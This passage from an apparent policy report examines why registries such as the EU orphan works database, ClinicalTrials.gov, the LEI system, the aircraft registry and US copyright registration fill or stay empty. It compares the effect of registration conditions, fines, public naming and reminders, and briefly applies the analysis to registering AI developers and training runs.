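The figures for the two early years come from the IPO's *Orphan works registered in the UK* (2018), which also reports that applications from 2016–17 brought in only £812 in application fees and about £2,000 in licence fees. Heritage institutions made only 12 of the 40 applications in the year to August 2020, according to the IPO's *Orphan works licensing scheme* (2020). The total since launch comes from the IPO's *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020), which also reports that the office had refused no applications and that applicants had withdrawn 49. Twenty people had come forward as owners, and the IPO had compensated none of them.

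Removing most of the legal risk was therefore not enough to fill a register. The comparison is imperfect because the scheme also charged fees, set an expiry date and applied only within the UK. None of the five British institutions that Stobo and colleagues interviewed had used it for digitisation. Staff at the National Library of Scotland blamed the cost, bureaucracy, time and limit of 30 works per application. The British Film Institute found that the form made little sense for films, which usually have several rightsholders.

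Since Brexit, British institutions can no longer use the EU exception, and the licensing scheme is their remaining statutory route. Licensing the 11,443 works they had in the EU database, in batches of 30, would cost about £30,500 in application fees. They would also owe licence fees and have to update their searches at each renewal.

### Other explanations

A wider scope for the directive would have changed the mix of entries more than the total. Critics often object that it excludes stand-alone photographs, commercial users and most offline uses, and about half of the eligible institutions in Milieu's survey wanted it widened. Photographs were in demand in Britain, where they made up 202 of the first 263 works in applications. But the British scheme had almost none of these restrictions and attracted only about a thousand works in six years. In the EU, libraries registered hardly any published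 books, although the directive covered them from the start.

Lobbying by rightsholders is a less straightforward explanation. The British photographers' group Stop43 campaigned against licensing and warned its members that they would soon lose ownership of their pictures. Picture agencies and photographers also resisted extending the EU directive to stand-alone images, because websites often strip out the data that identifies the photographer. Britain included photographs in its scheme despite the campaign, and the register still stayed small. Lobbying could have had an effect earlier, by producing the search and compensation rules. Those rules protect owners, but neither the Milieu study nor the Commission's review identifies who asked for them. If rightsholders did, their lobbying would explain why C and E are high, and would complement the decision rule as an explanation.

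An easier legal route now exists for works that are no longer on sale. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a library only has to make a reasonable effort to check that a work is out of commerce, without looking for the individual owner, and then declare it on a separate EUIPO portal. It gets a licence from a collective management organisation, which licenses works on behalf of many owners. If no sufficiently representative organisation exists, the library can rely on an exception instead. Since practically all orphan works are also out of commerce, a library that can use this route has little reason to use the orphan works database.

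The 2019 rules can't be the original cause, because countries had not yet put them into national law when Milieu's researchers counted 18,649 works in the database. But some countries had their own versions much earlier. In the Nordic countries, one collective licence can cover even owners who never joined the licensing organisation, and institutions there told the researchers that they used it in preference to the orphan works exception. Finland, Norway and Iceland had no entries in the database, Sweden had 16 and Denmark had 68. Spain, Greece, Bulgaria and Romania also had no entries, though the study lists no comparable scheme in any of them. Germany and Poland had licensing for out-of-commerce works and were still among the largest contributors. An easier alternative probably explains the low Nordic numbers, but it can't explain why other countries registered so few works.

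Lack of money must account for some of the shortfall. Many institutions can't afford large digitisation projects, and those that can tend to start with works in the public domain, which need no clearance. But this doesn't explain the shortfall in works that institutions had already digitised. In 2020 the Europeana portal, which gathers material from heritage collections across Europe, carried about 30,000 items marked as orphans, well above the number in the official database.

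### The Global Repertoire Database

The Global Repertoire Database, a music database of the same period, failed even though the organizations meant to register works in it already had the data. Music publishers, collecting societies and online music services began planning it around 2009, after the European Commission convened talks. It was to be a single worldwide record of who controls the rights in each song. Streaming services need to know this because several writers may own shares of one song, and different societies may license those shares in different countries.

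The societies had spent decades building their own registers of songs, so they had no need to search for unknown owners. They disagreed about who should pay for the common database and who would control it. Several withdrew their funding, and the project collapsed in 2014.

Under the rule, the pamphlet library faces a high C and a low E, while a collecting society faces a low C and a high E. The society's records are part of what it sells, so once they are in a shared database, a rival can use them and the society loses some of its control over licensing. Simpler forms would not have saved the project. AI developers are more like the collecting societies than the library, since a firm knows what it has trained and may not want others to know.

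EUIPO has since taken a more modest approach to copyright data. In a May 2026 study, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study*, it proposes linking existing databases and leaving each owner in control of its own. This avoids the dispute over who runs the central copy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep records complete and up to date. EUIPO accepts in the study that common technical standards won't achieve that without incentives.

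## Registration as a condition of publishing, trading or suing

Libraries had little reason to register orphan works, because registration gave them almost nothing they couldn't get by publishing without it. Other registries have filled within months, after someone began withholding a benefit from anyone who hadn't registered. Such a rule, called a registration condition, must specify the benefit, who must withhold it, and when that party checks for an entry.

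Registration conditions take three forms. Under a refusal to deal, a third party such as a journal or a broker turns away anyone who has not registered. Under a priority rule, people can go ahead without registering, but the law gives them a weaker right than registrants get. Under a bar on suing, people who have not registered keep their rights but cannot enforce them in court.

| Registry | What the unregistered lose | Who looks for the entry | When |
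|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Publication in a participating journal | The editor | When the paper arrives |
| Legal Entity Identifiers | Trades through an EU investment firm | The firm | Before the trade |
| Loans and leases on aircraft | Priority over other creditors | Rival lenders | Before they lend |
| US copyright | The right to sue, and some kinds of damages | The defendant and the court | When the lawsuit begins |

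In all four, registry staff no longer have to find people who haven't registered. Those people bring a manuscript, order or lawsuit to an institution that would have handled it anyway, and that institution checks whether they have registered.

The rule for a registrant's choice included a term A, the value of the access that someone loses by not registering. For a registration condition it breaks down into

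A = m × r × L

where m is the chance that the registrant will ever reach the checking party, r is the chance that this party really does refuse the unregistered, and L is what a refusal costs once the registrant has turned to the next best option. If any of them is close to zero, the condition gives almost no reason to register.

### The medical journals' deadline

A company that runs five trials of a drug and publishes the two that went well gives doctors a false picture. If it has to register every trial at the start, readers can see that three are missing. A 1997 US law required this for drug trials in serious or life-threatening conditions, and the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. But in mid-2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that drug companies had registered only 66 per cent of the trials they were obliged to, compared with 95 per cent for trials funded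 by the National Institutes of Health, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which represents several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005.

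In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005), Zarin, Tse and Ide counted entries before and after that deadline. They worked at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry.

| Entries | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment trials, US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 13% |
| Treatment trials, industry | 2,064 | 4,734 | 129% |
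| Treatment trials, universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 1,667% |
| All entries, including observational studies | 13,153 | 22,714 | 73% |

### Did the journals cause the rise?

The details suggest that the journals' requirement caused the rise, though a before-and-after rise can have many causes. Most of the new entries arrived in the weeks around 13 September. Federal agencies, which had already registered nearly everything they had to, added few. The 1997 law applied only to trials under an FDA application to test a new drug on people, but companies' entries for trials without such an application rose from 77 to 1,348. Of the trials that universities and similar bodies added, 52 per cent took place outside the United States.

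The National Library of Medicine (NLM 2005) described two other changes. Until October 2004, ClinicalTrials.gov accepted most trials outside the FDA's process only if they had certain kinds of funding. Then, in January 2005, drug industry associations publicly encouraged their members to register trials. The wider scope made the university entries possible, but there were still only 273 of them seven months later. The industry associations' encouragement is a stronger alternative explanation for the companies' share, but it came four months after the editors' announcement and may have been partly a response to it.

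The September figures also overstate the lasting effect, because trials that had been running for years all had to register at once. Viergever (2015) covers registries worldwide over a longer period. New registrations rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013, and the ratio of registrations to published trial papers rose fivefold. The rise was steepest between 2004 and 2005, though more gradual in Asia. The journals very probably caused most of the jump in 2005. The later growth was not all due to them, because a stricter US law followed in 2007 and ethics boards also began to ask about registration.

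Zarin and colleagues could not calculate what share of trials was registered because nobody knew how many trials there were. Ethics committees have that information, because they must approve a trial before it starts. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, used committee files to follow 347 trials approved in 2016 in Switzerland, Britain, Germany and Canada. They left out pilot studies, the earliest safety trials and trials that never enrolled anyone. Researchers had registered 94.2 per cent of the rest, and 84.7 per cent before the first patient joined. Both figures were almost the same in a similar sample from 2012.

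In the same counts, 247 of the 249 trials that appeared in a journal were registered (99 per cent), compared with 80 of the 98 that didn't (82 per cent). Careful teams may be better at both registering and publishing, so the gap doesn't measure the journals' effect exactly. Even so, 82 per cent is high for trials that produced no paper. One likely reason is that registration is due at the start, when a team still hopes to publish and can't yet know whether it will. If the journals had required registration only by the time of submission, a team with disappointing results could have skipped both the paper and the register.

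### Late and empty entries

That advantage disappears if editors accept late registration, and many do. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, traced 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 that had not been properly registered in advance. Of these, 146 were registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 were not registered at all. In total, 155 of the 176 were published, nearly all in other journals, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rule. Only 24 of the published papers openly acknowledged the problem.

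L was small for these authors, who missed out on one prestigious journal and published elsewhere, typically a year after their first submission. Much of that year would have passed anyway, since most papers take months to appear and leading journals reject most of what they receive. The value of r is harder to estimate because the sample contains only trials that *The BMJ*'s editors caught. But a journal that overlooks a late registration date gains a paper and loses nothing, because the ICMJE has no procedure for checking whether journals follow the rule. It used to list journals that said they followed it, but dropped the list in April 2025 over doubts about its accuracy.

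Editors can't rely on authors' word either. When *The BMJ* asked authors who had registered late whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered, and 60 of them incorrectly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question. Blanco and colleagues took enrolment dates from the manuscripts instead of the registries, because earlier researchers had found that some authors changed the start date in a registry to make a late entry look timely.

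Stricter journal policies do seem to increase registration. Among 149 published trials of Covid-19 treatments, researchers had registered in advance 69 per cent of those in journals that followed the ICMJE's policy and 26 per cent of those in other journals, according to *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*. Better-organised teams probably aim for stricter journals, which would explain part of the difference.

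Journal editors can require a registration number without getting an informative entry. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov listed a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. The editors required that field, and by October Merck had corrected all but one entry. GlaxoSmithKline still had uninformative names in 21 per cent of its entries and Pfizer in 11 per cent.

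The registry's form made it optional to state a trial's primary outcome, the main result by which the trial will be judged. Naming it in advance stops researchers from picking whichever measure turned out well. Companies left the field blank in 24 per cent of the trials they added that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239, so difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. Zarin and colleagues then graded 657 completed answers from the ten largest drug companies. Only 31 per cent gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it. Some of the rest were only a word or two, such as "tolerability".

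### "No LEI, no trade"

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, fund, charity or other organisation that takes part in financial transactions. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. Each code's public record gives the holder's official name, address and parent companies. Competing issuers, supervised by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), sell the codes and recheck each record once a year for a fee.

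From 3 January 2018, EU law barred investment firms from making a reportable trade for a client that was eligible for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) but had not supplied one. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2017), called this rule "No-LEI No-Trade". Firms also had to include the client's LEI when they reported these trades to the authorities, which gave them their own reason to comply.

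The monthly counts below come from *GLEIF Published the Quarterly Global LEI System Business Report* (Wolf, 2018), which Wolf wrote while he was GLEIF's chief executive. The early 2017 figure comes from WatersTechnology's *LEI Uptake Still Brisk Post-Mifid II Deadline* (2018), and the early 2018 figure comes from GLEIF (2018).

| Period | New LEIs |
|---|---|
| January to March 2017 | about 19,000 |
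| October 2017 | 105,525 |
| November 2017 | 118,195 |
| December 2017 | 163,059 |
| January to March 2018 | 167,353 |

Issuers sold about 20 times as many codes in the last quarter of 2017 as in the first. Growth was strongest in EU countries, and sales fell by more than half after the deadline. The rule is the most likely cause, because it explains both the timing and the location of the growth. Demand stayed high in early 2018 partly because ESMA had softened the rule in December. It temporarily let firms serve a client without a code if they first collected the paperwork and applied on the client's behalf. This kept markets open and made registration less work for clients, because the firms that checked for codes now also applied for them.

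### Codes that nobody renewed

By December 2017, 84 per cent of all LEIs were in good standing, a higher share than before. The share rose because the rush to register had left about half of all codes less than a year old, too new to be overdue for renewal. The number of lapsed codes still grew by some 30,000 during the year.

Holders renewed on time more than 72 per cent of the codes issued in the last quarter of 2017, which were due for renewal a year later, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2019). The EU average was 70 per cent, so organisations that registered under pressure were no more neglectful than the rest. Upkeep has since worsened. In the second quarter of 2026, the EU renewal rate, including Britain, was 61.3 per cent, and only 62 per cent of the world's 3.1 million active codes were in good standing, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report*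 (2026).

The trading rule gives clients little reason to renew their LEIs. According to Perrott's *LEI Status Requirements* (2025), the investment firm's own LEI must be current in EU trade reports, but the buyer's and seller's may have lapsed. A client therefore has to pass the check only once. ESMA's *LEI of the issuer* (2016) likewise told trading venues that they did not have to make sure the issuer of a security had renewed. Saxo, a bank, requires customers to have a current LEI for derivatives and for borrowing against their investments, but accepts an expired one for ordinary stocks and bonds, according to its *Renewing a Legal Entity Identifier LEI code*.

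LEI renewal rates should be higher where the check recurs, and India offers some support for this. Its central bank made an LEI a condition for renewing or enlarging large loans (GLEIF, 2024), so borrowers must show the code again at each loan renewal. A-Team Insight once put LEI renewal at 95.5 per cent in India, against 54 per cent in the United States and 47 per cent in Britain. India's rate has since fallen to 78.5 per cent, still well above the global 57.1 per cent. Japan's rate is higher, at 89.8 per cent, so repeated checks at a bank are not the only way to keep a register current.

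A lapsed code still identifies the same organisation, but its name, address and owners are no longer checked every year. This hardly matters for a charity that sold some inherited shares in 2018 and never traded again. It matters more for a firm that still trades under a record nobody has checked for years.

GLEIF's headline measure of data quality doesn't capture how many codes have lapsed. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for February shows 1,139,684 lapsed codes, more than a third of the total, alongside scores of at least 99.99 out of 100 in the listed categories, including 100 for timeliness. The tests check whether records follow the format and are internally consistent, so a record correctly marked as lapsed can pass.

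Two other measures are more informative. By June 2026, issuers had fully confirmed the names and addresses for 87.9 per cent of codes against official public sources, but only 51.2 per cent of the links to a direct parent with an LEI. Users can also challenge a record, and about 80 per cent of challenges in August led to a change, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026). People who rely on the data evidently find errors that the automatic tests miss.

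### Priority among an aircraft's creditors

The International Registry of aircraft interests opened in March 2006 under the Cape Town Convention, a treaty that protects lenders and lessors when an aircraft moves between countries. An entry identifies an airframe, engine or helicopter by manufacturer, model and serial number, and records who has a financial claim on it. The registry ranks competing claims on a "first-to-file" basis, so claimants have a reason to register without a gatekeeper having to turn anyone away.

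Suppose Bank A lends an airline $40 million against an aircraft and forgets to register the loan. Bank B then lends $30 million against the same aircraft and registers at once. The airline fails and the aircraft sells for $35 million. Bank B recovers its $30 million, and Bank A gets the remaining $5 million. If Bank A had registered first, it would have received the whole $35 million. Failing to register cost Bank A $30 million, far more than any plausible filing fee.

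The same rule gives people a reason to consult the registry. Bank B will search it before lending, because an earlier claim would rank ahead of its own. Bank A also has good reason to get the details right, because a claim under the wrong serial number might not protect it. Without that incentive, an official would have to inspect the entries to make sure they were accurate.

In its first three months the registry signed up more than 3,500 users, four times as many as planners had expected in the whole first year, according to TravelDailyNews' *Aircraft equipment registry exceeds expectations*. AvBuyer's *What are the fastest growing registries in the world* reports 136,020 registrations in the latest year it covers, the highest annual total since the launch, and 74 parties to the treaty by the end of 2018.

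These figures are weaker evidence that the priority rule caused registrations than the figures for trials or LEIs are for their rules. The registry didn't exist before the priority rule, so the only baseline is a forecast, which may have been inaccurate. Registrations also grow as more countries join and airlines buy more aircraft. The number of registrations doesn't measure coverage either, because one aircraft can carry several claims and an aircraft its owner bought outright may carry none. Still, the example of the two banks suggests that few lenders would knowingly leave a large claim unregistered.

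Filing with one register can also be a condition of entry in another. Owners of American aircraft must file with the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to get the code they need for an entry in the international register. The national register gains entries because owners value the international one.

### Copyright and the right to sue

In the United States, copyright arises as soon as an author writes down or records a work, and registration is optional. But under the Copyright Act, the owner of an American work can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. An owner who registers only after the infringement began generally can't claim lawyers' fees or statutory damages, unless they registered within three months of publication. Courts can award statutory damages without proof of loss, usually between $750 and $30,000 per work.

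The two conditions create different incentives about when to register. A photographer who finds a stolen picture on a website can register it that week and then sue, but can get statutory damages only by having registered before any dispute was in sight. Giving early registrants a better right therefore discourages late entries, which a bar on suing allows.

Few works justify the fee on their own. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report FY 2025* lists 510,003 claims and $33.6 million in registration fees, or about $66 a claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a photograph has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit and that early registration would add $10,000 to the proceeds. The expected gain from registering is then $10, too little to justify a $66 fee. The office also accepts groups of photographs in one application. At the same fee, registering 500 together would cost 13 cents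 each, which makes registration worthwhile. Calculations like this explain why a register with hundreds of thousands of new entries a year can still omit almost everything people write, draw and photograph.

The people who register copyrights are not typical. According to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026), a Copyright Office study that month found that many registrations come from urban areas with older, better-educated and higher-earning residents. Registration lets copyright owners sue, and that right is worth most to people who can afford a lawsuit.

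The annual totals are a poor measure of how much the conditions matter. A law that took effect in March 1989 removed one reason to register by exempting most foreign works from the bar on suing, yet registrations rose from 565,801 in 1988 to 643,602 in 1990. Foreign owners still had to register to claim statutory damages, and there may have been too few of them to affect the total. In March 2019 the Supreme Court tightened the bar by ruling that owners had to wait for the office's decision on their application before suing. Registrations fell from 547,837 in 2019 to 367,307 in 2020, but the drop is not good evidence of the ruling's effect because the pandemic closed offices in 2020.

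Registrations fell by 56 per cent between 2007 and 2008, to 232,907, the sharpest fall in recent decades. The cause was a backlog of claims that built up while the office reorganised its work, not a change in incentives. In 2010 the total was 636,527, so an evaluator comparing 2008 with 2010 would see registrations nearly triple without any change in the law. Applications received are therefore a safer measure than registrations completed.

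Copyright's conditions have an advantage over the journals' rule because they give someone a reason to find fault with the entry. A defendant may escape a lawsuit by showing that the owner knowingly gave false information, and judges must ask the Copyright Office whether it would have refused the registration had it known. The office answered such questions in four cases in the 2025 fiscal year. Only the few entries that end up in court get this scrutiny, but they are the ones with money at stake.

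### What another registry would need

Registry designers who use this approach have to tie registration to something that registrants need from another party. An AI developer that sells access to a model needs customers, and one that rents chips needs a compute provider. A firm that trains on its own chips and keeps the model in-house may need neither.

Those who check registration also need their own reason to refuse unregistered developers. Lenders have their money at stake and investment firms have a reporting duty, but a journal loses nothing by accepting a late registration. If customers or compute providers are to do the checking, the law would have to make them liable for dealing with unregistered developers, and it would have to cover enough of them that a developer refused by one can't simply go to another. They must also be able to check with little effort, for example by looking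 up a number in a public list.

Whether an entry is filed in time to be useful depends on when it is checked. If officials want to know about a training run before it starts, the developer should have to show the entry when reserving the chips, since a check at the model's release would come months too late. If the information goes out of date, registration should be a condition of a benefit that the registrant needs repeatedly, and whoever checks must treat an expired entry as no entry.

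Someone must check the contents of a registration as well as its registration number. Whoever checks the number can also check a simple field, such as the drug's name. For anything harder, the registry needs inspectors, an opponent with a motive to find errors, or a registrant who suffers from its own mistakes.

When registration is a condition, the registry must also work fast, because its delays hold up the registrant. The US Copyright Office took 2.5 months on average to process a claim at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The owner of an American work must wait for the office's decision before suing, and can pay extra to expedite it.

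## Fines, public naming and reminders

Many medical journals refuse to publish trials that researchers didn't register in advance, but they don't require researchers to post the results in the registry afterwards. The American law that requires sponsors to post results therefore relies on fines, which can exceed $10,000 a day for each trial, but the FDA had not imposed any by July 2026.

In the rule for a registrant's choice, legislators set F, the size of the fine, but have less control over p, the chance that anyone pays it. That chance has three parts:

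p = s × d × i

where s is the chance that the duty survives long enough for anyone to enforce it, d is the chance that officials discover the missing entry, and i is the chance that they then impose the fine.

A missing entry can also cost the registrant its reputation. If q is the chance that someone important to the registrant finds out, and R is the loss of grants, customers or standing that follows, the registrant will file when

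B + A + (p × F) + (q × R) > C + E

An office can raise q by publishing a list of late filers, without having to prove anything in court. The rule also assumes that registrants weigh their options, but some forget to file, and a reminder may be enough for them.

### Fines for missing trial results

A 2007 law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The sponsor is the company, university or other body that starts and controls a trial. For a decade people disagreed about which trials the law covered, until a regulation clarified this in January 2017. The first results under the regulation were due a year later.

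For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and used its own fields to identify 4,209 trials with results due.

| Results by 16 September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share on time had been flat since July 2018. US government bodies did worst, meeting the deadline for 31.4 per cent of the trials they sponsored. Experience seems to matter, since the odds of reporting, after adjustment for other differences, were 17 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Companies were more punctual than non-commercial sponsors, but when they missed a deadline, their results were more likely to stay missing. Perhaps universities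 tend to miss deadlines because they are disorganised, while companies that miss a deadline are more likely to have done so on purpose.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines by then, or about $1.6 million for each trial in breach. They found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement action under the 2017 regulation.

The daily fine is less threatening than it looks because it starts so late. According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020), the FDA first sends a warning letter, called a pre-notice, and reviews the case again 30 days later. If the results are still missing, it publishes a formal notice of noncompliance and gives the sponsor another 30 days. It then decides whether to seek a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000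 for each further day. A sponsor can therefore ignore the original deadline, wait for the formal notice and post its results within the 30 days with little risk of a fine. Sponsors would have owed most of the $4 billion only if they had kept ignoring formal notices.

Few sponsors reach that stage. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices since 2021 and no penalties. That spring the FDA (2026) had identified more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. Even if all eight notices had concerned trials in that group, they would have covered fewer than one in 375 of them.

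### Why the FDA prefers letters

In 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices. The FDA (2024) declined both requests. It explained that it must assemble evidence and witnesses to impose a fine, and that the sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative judge, appeal to a departmental board and then go to federal court. A $10,000 fine could easily cost more to impose than it brings in.

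The FDA also argued that no software can reliably identify the trials the law covers, so staff must check confidential documents by hand. Yet DeVito and colleagues had used software to identify thousands of these trials, because the 2017 regulation ties its criteria to fields in the registry. They excluded any trial whose status depended on the one confidential field, and pointed out that the law holds sponsors responsible for the accuracy of the fields. The two positions are compatible, because software is good enough to decide who gets a letter, but a fine of $10,000 a day needs evidence that will hold up on appeal.

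The FDA's experience supports using registry data to find offenders, since fewer than 5 per cent of its pre-notices came from inspections or complaints. The chance of discovery, d, is therefore fairly high for trials already in the registry, but i has so far been zero.

The agency did grant one of the campaigners' requests, and has published its pre-notices since December 2023. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* summarised this choice as more listings but no more fines. On 30 March 2026 the agency also messaged over 2,200 companies and researchers about the roughly 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. A spokesperson told RAPS that pre-notices, formal notices and fines might follow (*FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2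 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

By the FDA's count in 2026, 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the duty had no results. The figure for 2019 was 36.2 per cent, but it covered a different set of trials, because a court ruling in February 2020 extended the duty to trials from before 2017 (*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*). Results for new medicines are also slow to appear, taking more than a year on average across 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 (Kaplan 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). Some of that delay was probably lawful, because sponsors can get extra time for products that the FDA has not yet approved.

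Sponsors had reported results for about two-thirds of their covered trials by 2019, even though nobody had paid a fine. A company's lawyers or a university's research office may take a legal duty seriously whatever the chance of punishment. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results for 46 per cent of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, including trials not covered by the duty. The gap only suggests that the duty increases reporting, because the California trials were older and all had links to universities, which report less often than companies.

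### Public naming in Europe and America

European rules also require sponsors to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford found that sponsors had done so for only 49.5 per cent of 7,274 trials with results due (Wonder, 2018, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*). The Oxford group also built the EU TrialsTracker, a public website that ranks sponsors by their record and keeps the figures up to date.

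In January 2019 Norman Lamb, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, used data from the EU TrialsTracker in letters to 41 universities. Each letter gave the university's own reporting record, according to the Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data in Letters* (2019). The institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Follows-Up on Trials Transparency* (2019) reports that the committee also wrote to hospital trusts and returned to the subject later that year.

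Reporting rose from 50 per cent in January 2018 to 84 per cent in September 2023, according to Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025) in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. They link the rise to the tracker, its accompanying campaign and the demands that policymakers then made of institutions. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. But *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* reports that a few countries accounted for most of the progress, although the tracker ranked sponsors from the other countries too. That suggests national pressure did more than the ranking alone.

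The American evidence supports the same conclusion. The Oxford group runs a similar tracker for ClinicalTrials.gov, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names the sponsor of each overdue trial and adds up the fines the government could have claimed. It was online by January 2019, but the share of American trials reporting results on time stayed flat that year. A public list raises q only if it is read by someone the registrant can't ignore. For a British university, that could be a parliamentary committee interested in how it spends public money, but a private company with no public profile may have no such reader.

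Pressure to report results on one register may not improve reporting on another. In October 2020, well after Lamb's letters about the European register, 30 leading British universities still had not posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 1,468 completed trials, about nine in ten of those whose results were due under the World Health Organization's standard. The universities had little legal reason to post there, since American law applied to only four of the trials in the study.

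### What reminders achieve

Reminders are the best-tested of the three methods because researchers can send them to a random half of late filers and compare the two halves. Maruani and colleagues did this in 2014 with trials of drugs already on the market. They sent personalised emails to people responsible for trials that had no results in the registry more than a year after completion. The emails looked like a survey asking why the results were missing, which Applied Clinical Trials called "a 'cover' for the reminder". After three months, 19 per cent of the trials in the email group had results, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

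TranspariMED's *New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration* describes a similar experiment, which a German trial registry ran on 756 registrations that researchers had started but not finished. One group got an email about the harm of not registering, another got encouragement, and a third got nothing.

| Experiment | Outcome | With email | Without email |
|---|---|---|---|
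| Maruani and colleagues | Results posted within six months | 24% | 14% |
| German registry | Registration completed within five weeks | 11% | 4% |

In both experiments the email helped, but most recipients still did nothing. Some trials would have got results anyway, as 14 per cent of those in Maruani's comparison group did without a reminder. In Germany the two wordings produced similar numbers of completed registrations, but the encouraging email was much better at getting researchers to delete entries for studies that had never begun. Researchers were most likely to finish entries they had started less than 200 days earlier.

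Reminders work less well for trials that ended years ago. Franzen and colleagues sent individual report cards to 92 investigators at the Charité hospital in Berlin, covering 155 trials that had ended between 2014 and 2017. Most of those who answered a survey liked the idea. A year later, six of the trials had a new link to a publication, and one of those six had also posted its results. The study had no comparison group, but so little changed that the cards can't have had much effect. Finding the investigators took work because registries often remove contact details when a trial ends, so a registry that plans to send reminders should keep those details up to date.

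Johns Hopkins University's medical school achieved far more with a permanent support programme. Between 2015 and 2020, the share of its trials that broke registration or reporting rules fell from 44 to 2 per cent. Franzen and colleagues say such programmes combine audits, early reminders, training, central help and enforcement. The 2017 regulation, which took effect in the same period, may have contributed. Still, a fall of this size suggests that much non-reporting comes from a lack of staff and routine, which an institution can fix without waiting to be fined.

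If the FDA's messages of March 2026 work as well as Maruani's emails did, they will bring in about 300 extra sets of results from 3,000 trials. That would justify the small effort of sending them, but most of the missing results would still be missing. A registry office could measure the effect of its own reminders by sending them in two random batches a few months apart.

TranspariMED argues that reminders can't replace regulation and that regulators should register clinical trials themselves once an ethics committee approves them. Britain adopted this approach in a 2020 strategy. It works for registration because the committee already has the basic facts, but not for reporting results that only the sponsor has.

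### The Corporate Transparency Act

Severe penalties don't help if the duty they enforce is removed. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, over President Trump's veto, to reveal who owns or controls anonymous shell companies. The Act required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone with at least a 25 per cent stake or substantial control. Wilful violations carried a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, before adjustment for inflation, and up to two years in prison.

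The duty began on 1 January 2024, three years after the Act became law, and covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Most existing companies had until the end of that year to file. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled the Act unconstitutional, but the ruling applied only to the plaintiffs. In December a judge in Texas blocked the duty nationwide. An appeals court suspended that order and reinstated it three days later, and the Supreme Court suspended it again in January 2025.

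The Treasury withdrew most of the duty in March 2025 through an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the duty "burdensome" for law-abiding owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). FinCEN also announced it would delete the information US persons had already filed.

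Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they need to name only their foreign owners. A foreigner who wants to stay hidden can form an American company instead. The exemption could even raise the share of required companies that file. If nearly all of the few that remain do so, that share will be close to 100 per cent, even though the register omits most of the shell companies Congress had in mind.

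Millions of owners had filed before the exemption, some after paying for advice. Those who waited spent nothing and faced no penalty. Owners therefore have a reason to wait next time, because a low s reduces the expected fine, as a low i does.

The register was also hard to defend politically. Small businesses bore the cost immediately, while investigators would have needed time to show what they could do with the data. The public had no access to the data, so few people outside government would have noticed the register's loss. The Treasury was also able to exempt nearly everyone by rule, without Congress repealing the Act. A legislature that wants a register to last could write narrower exemption powers into the statute and have the office open the data to its intended users early.

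### Small automatic fines or rare large ones

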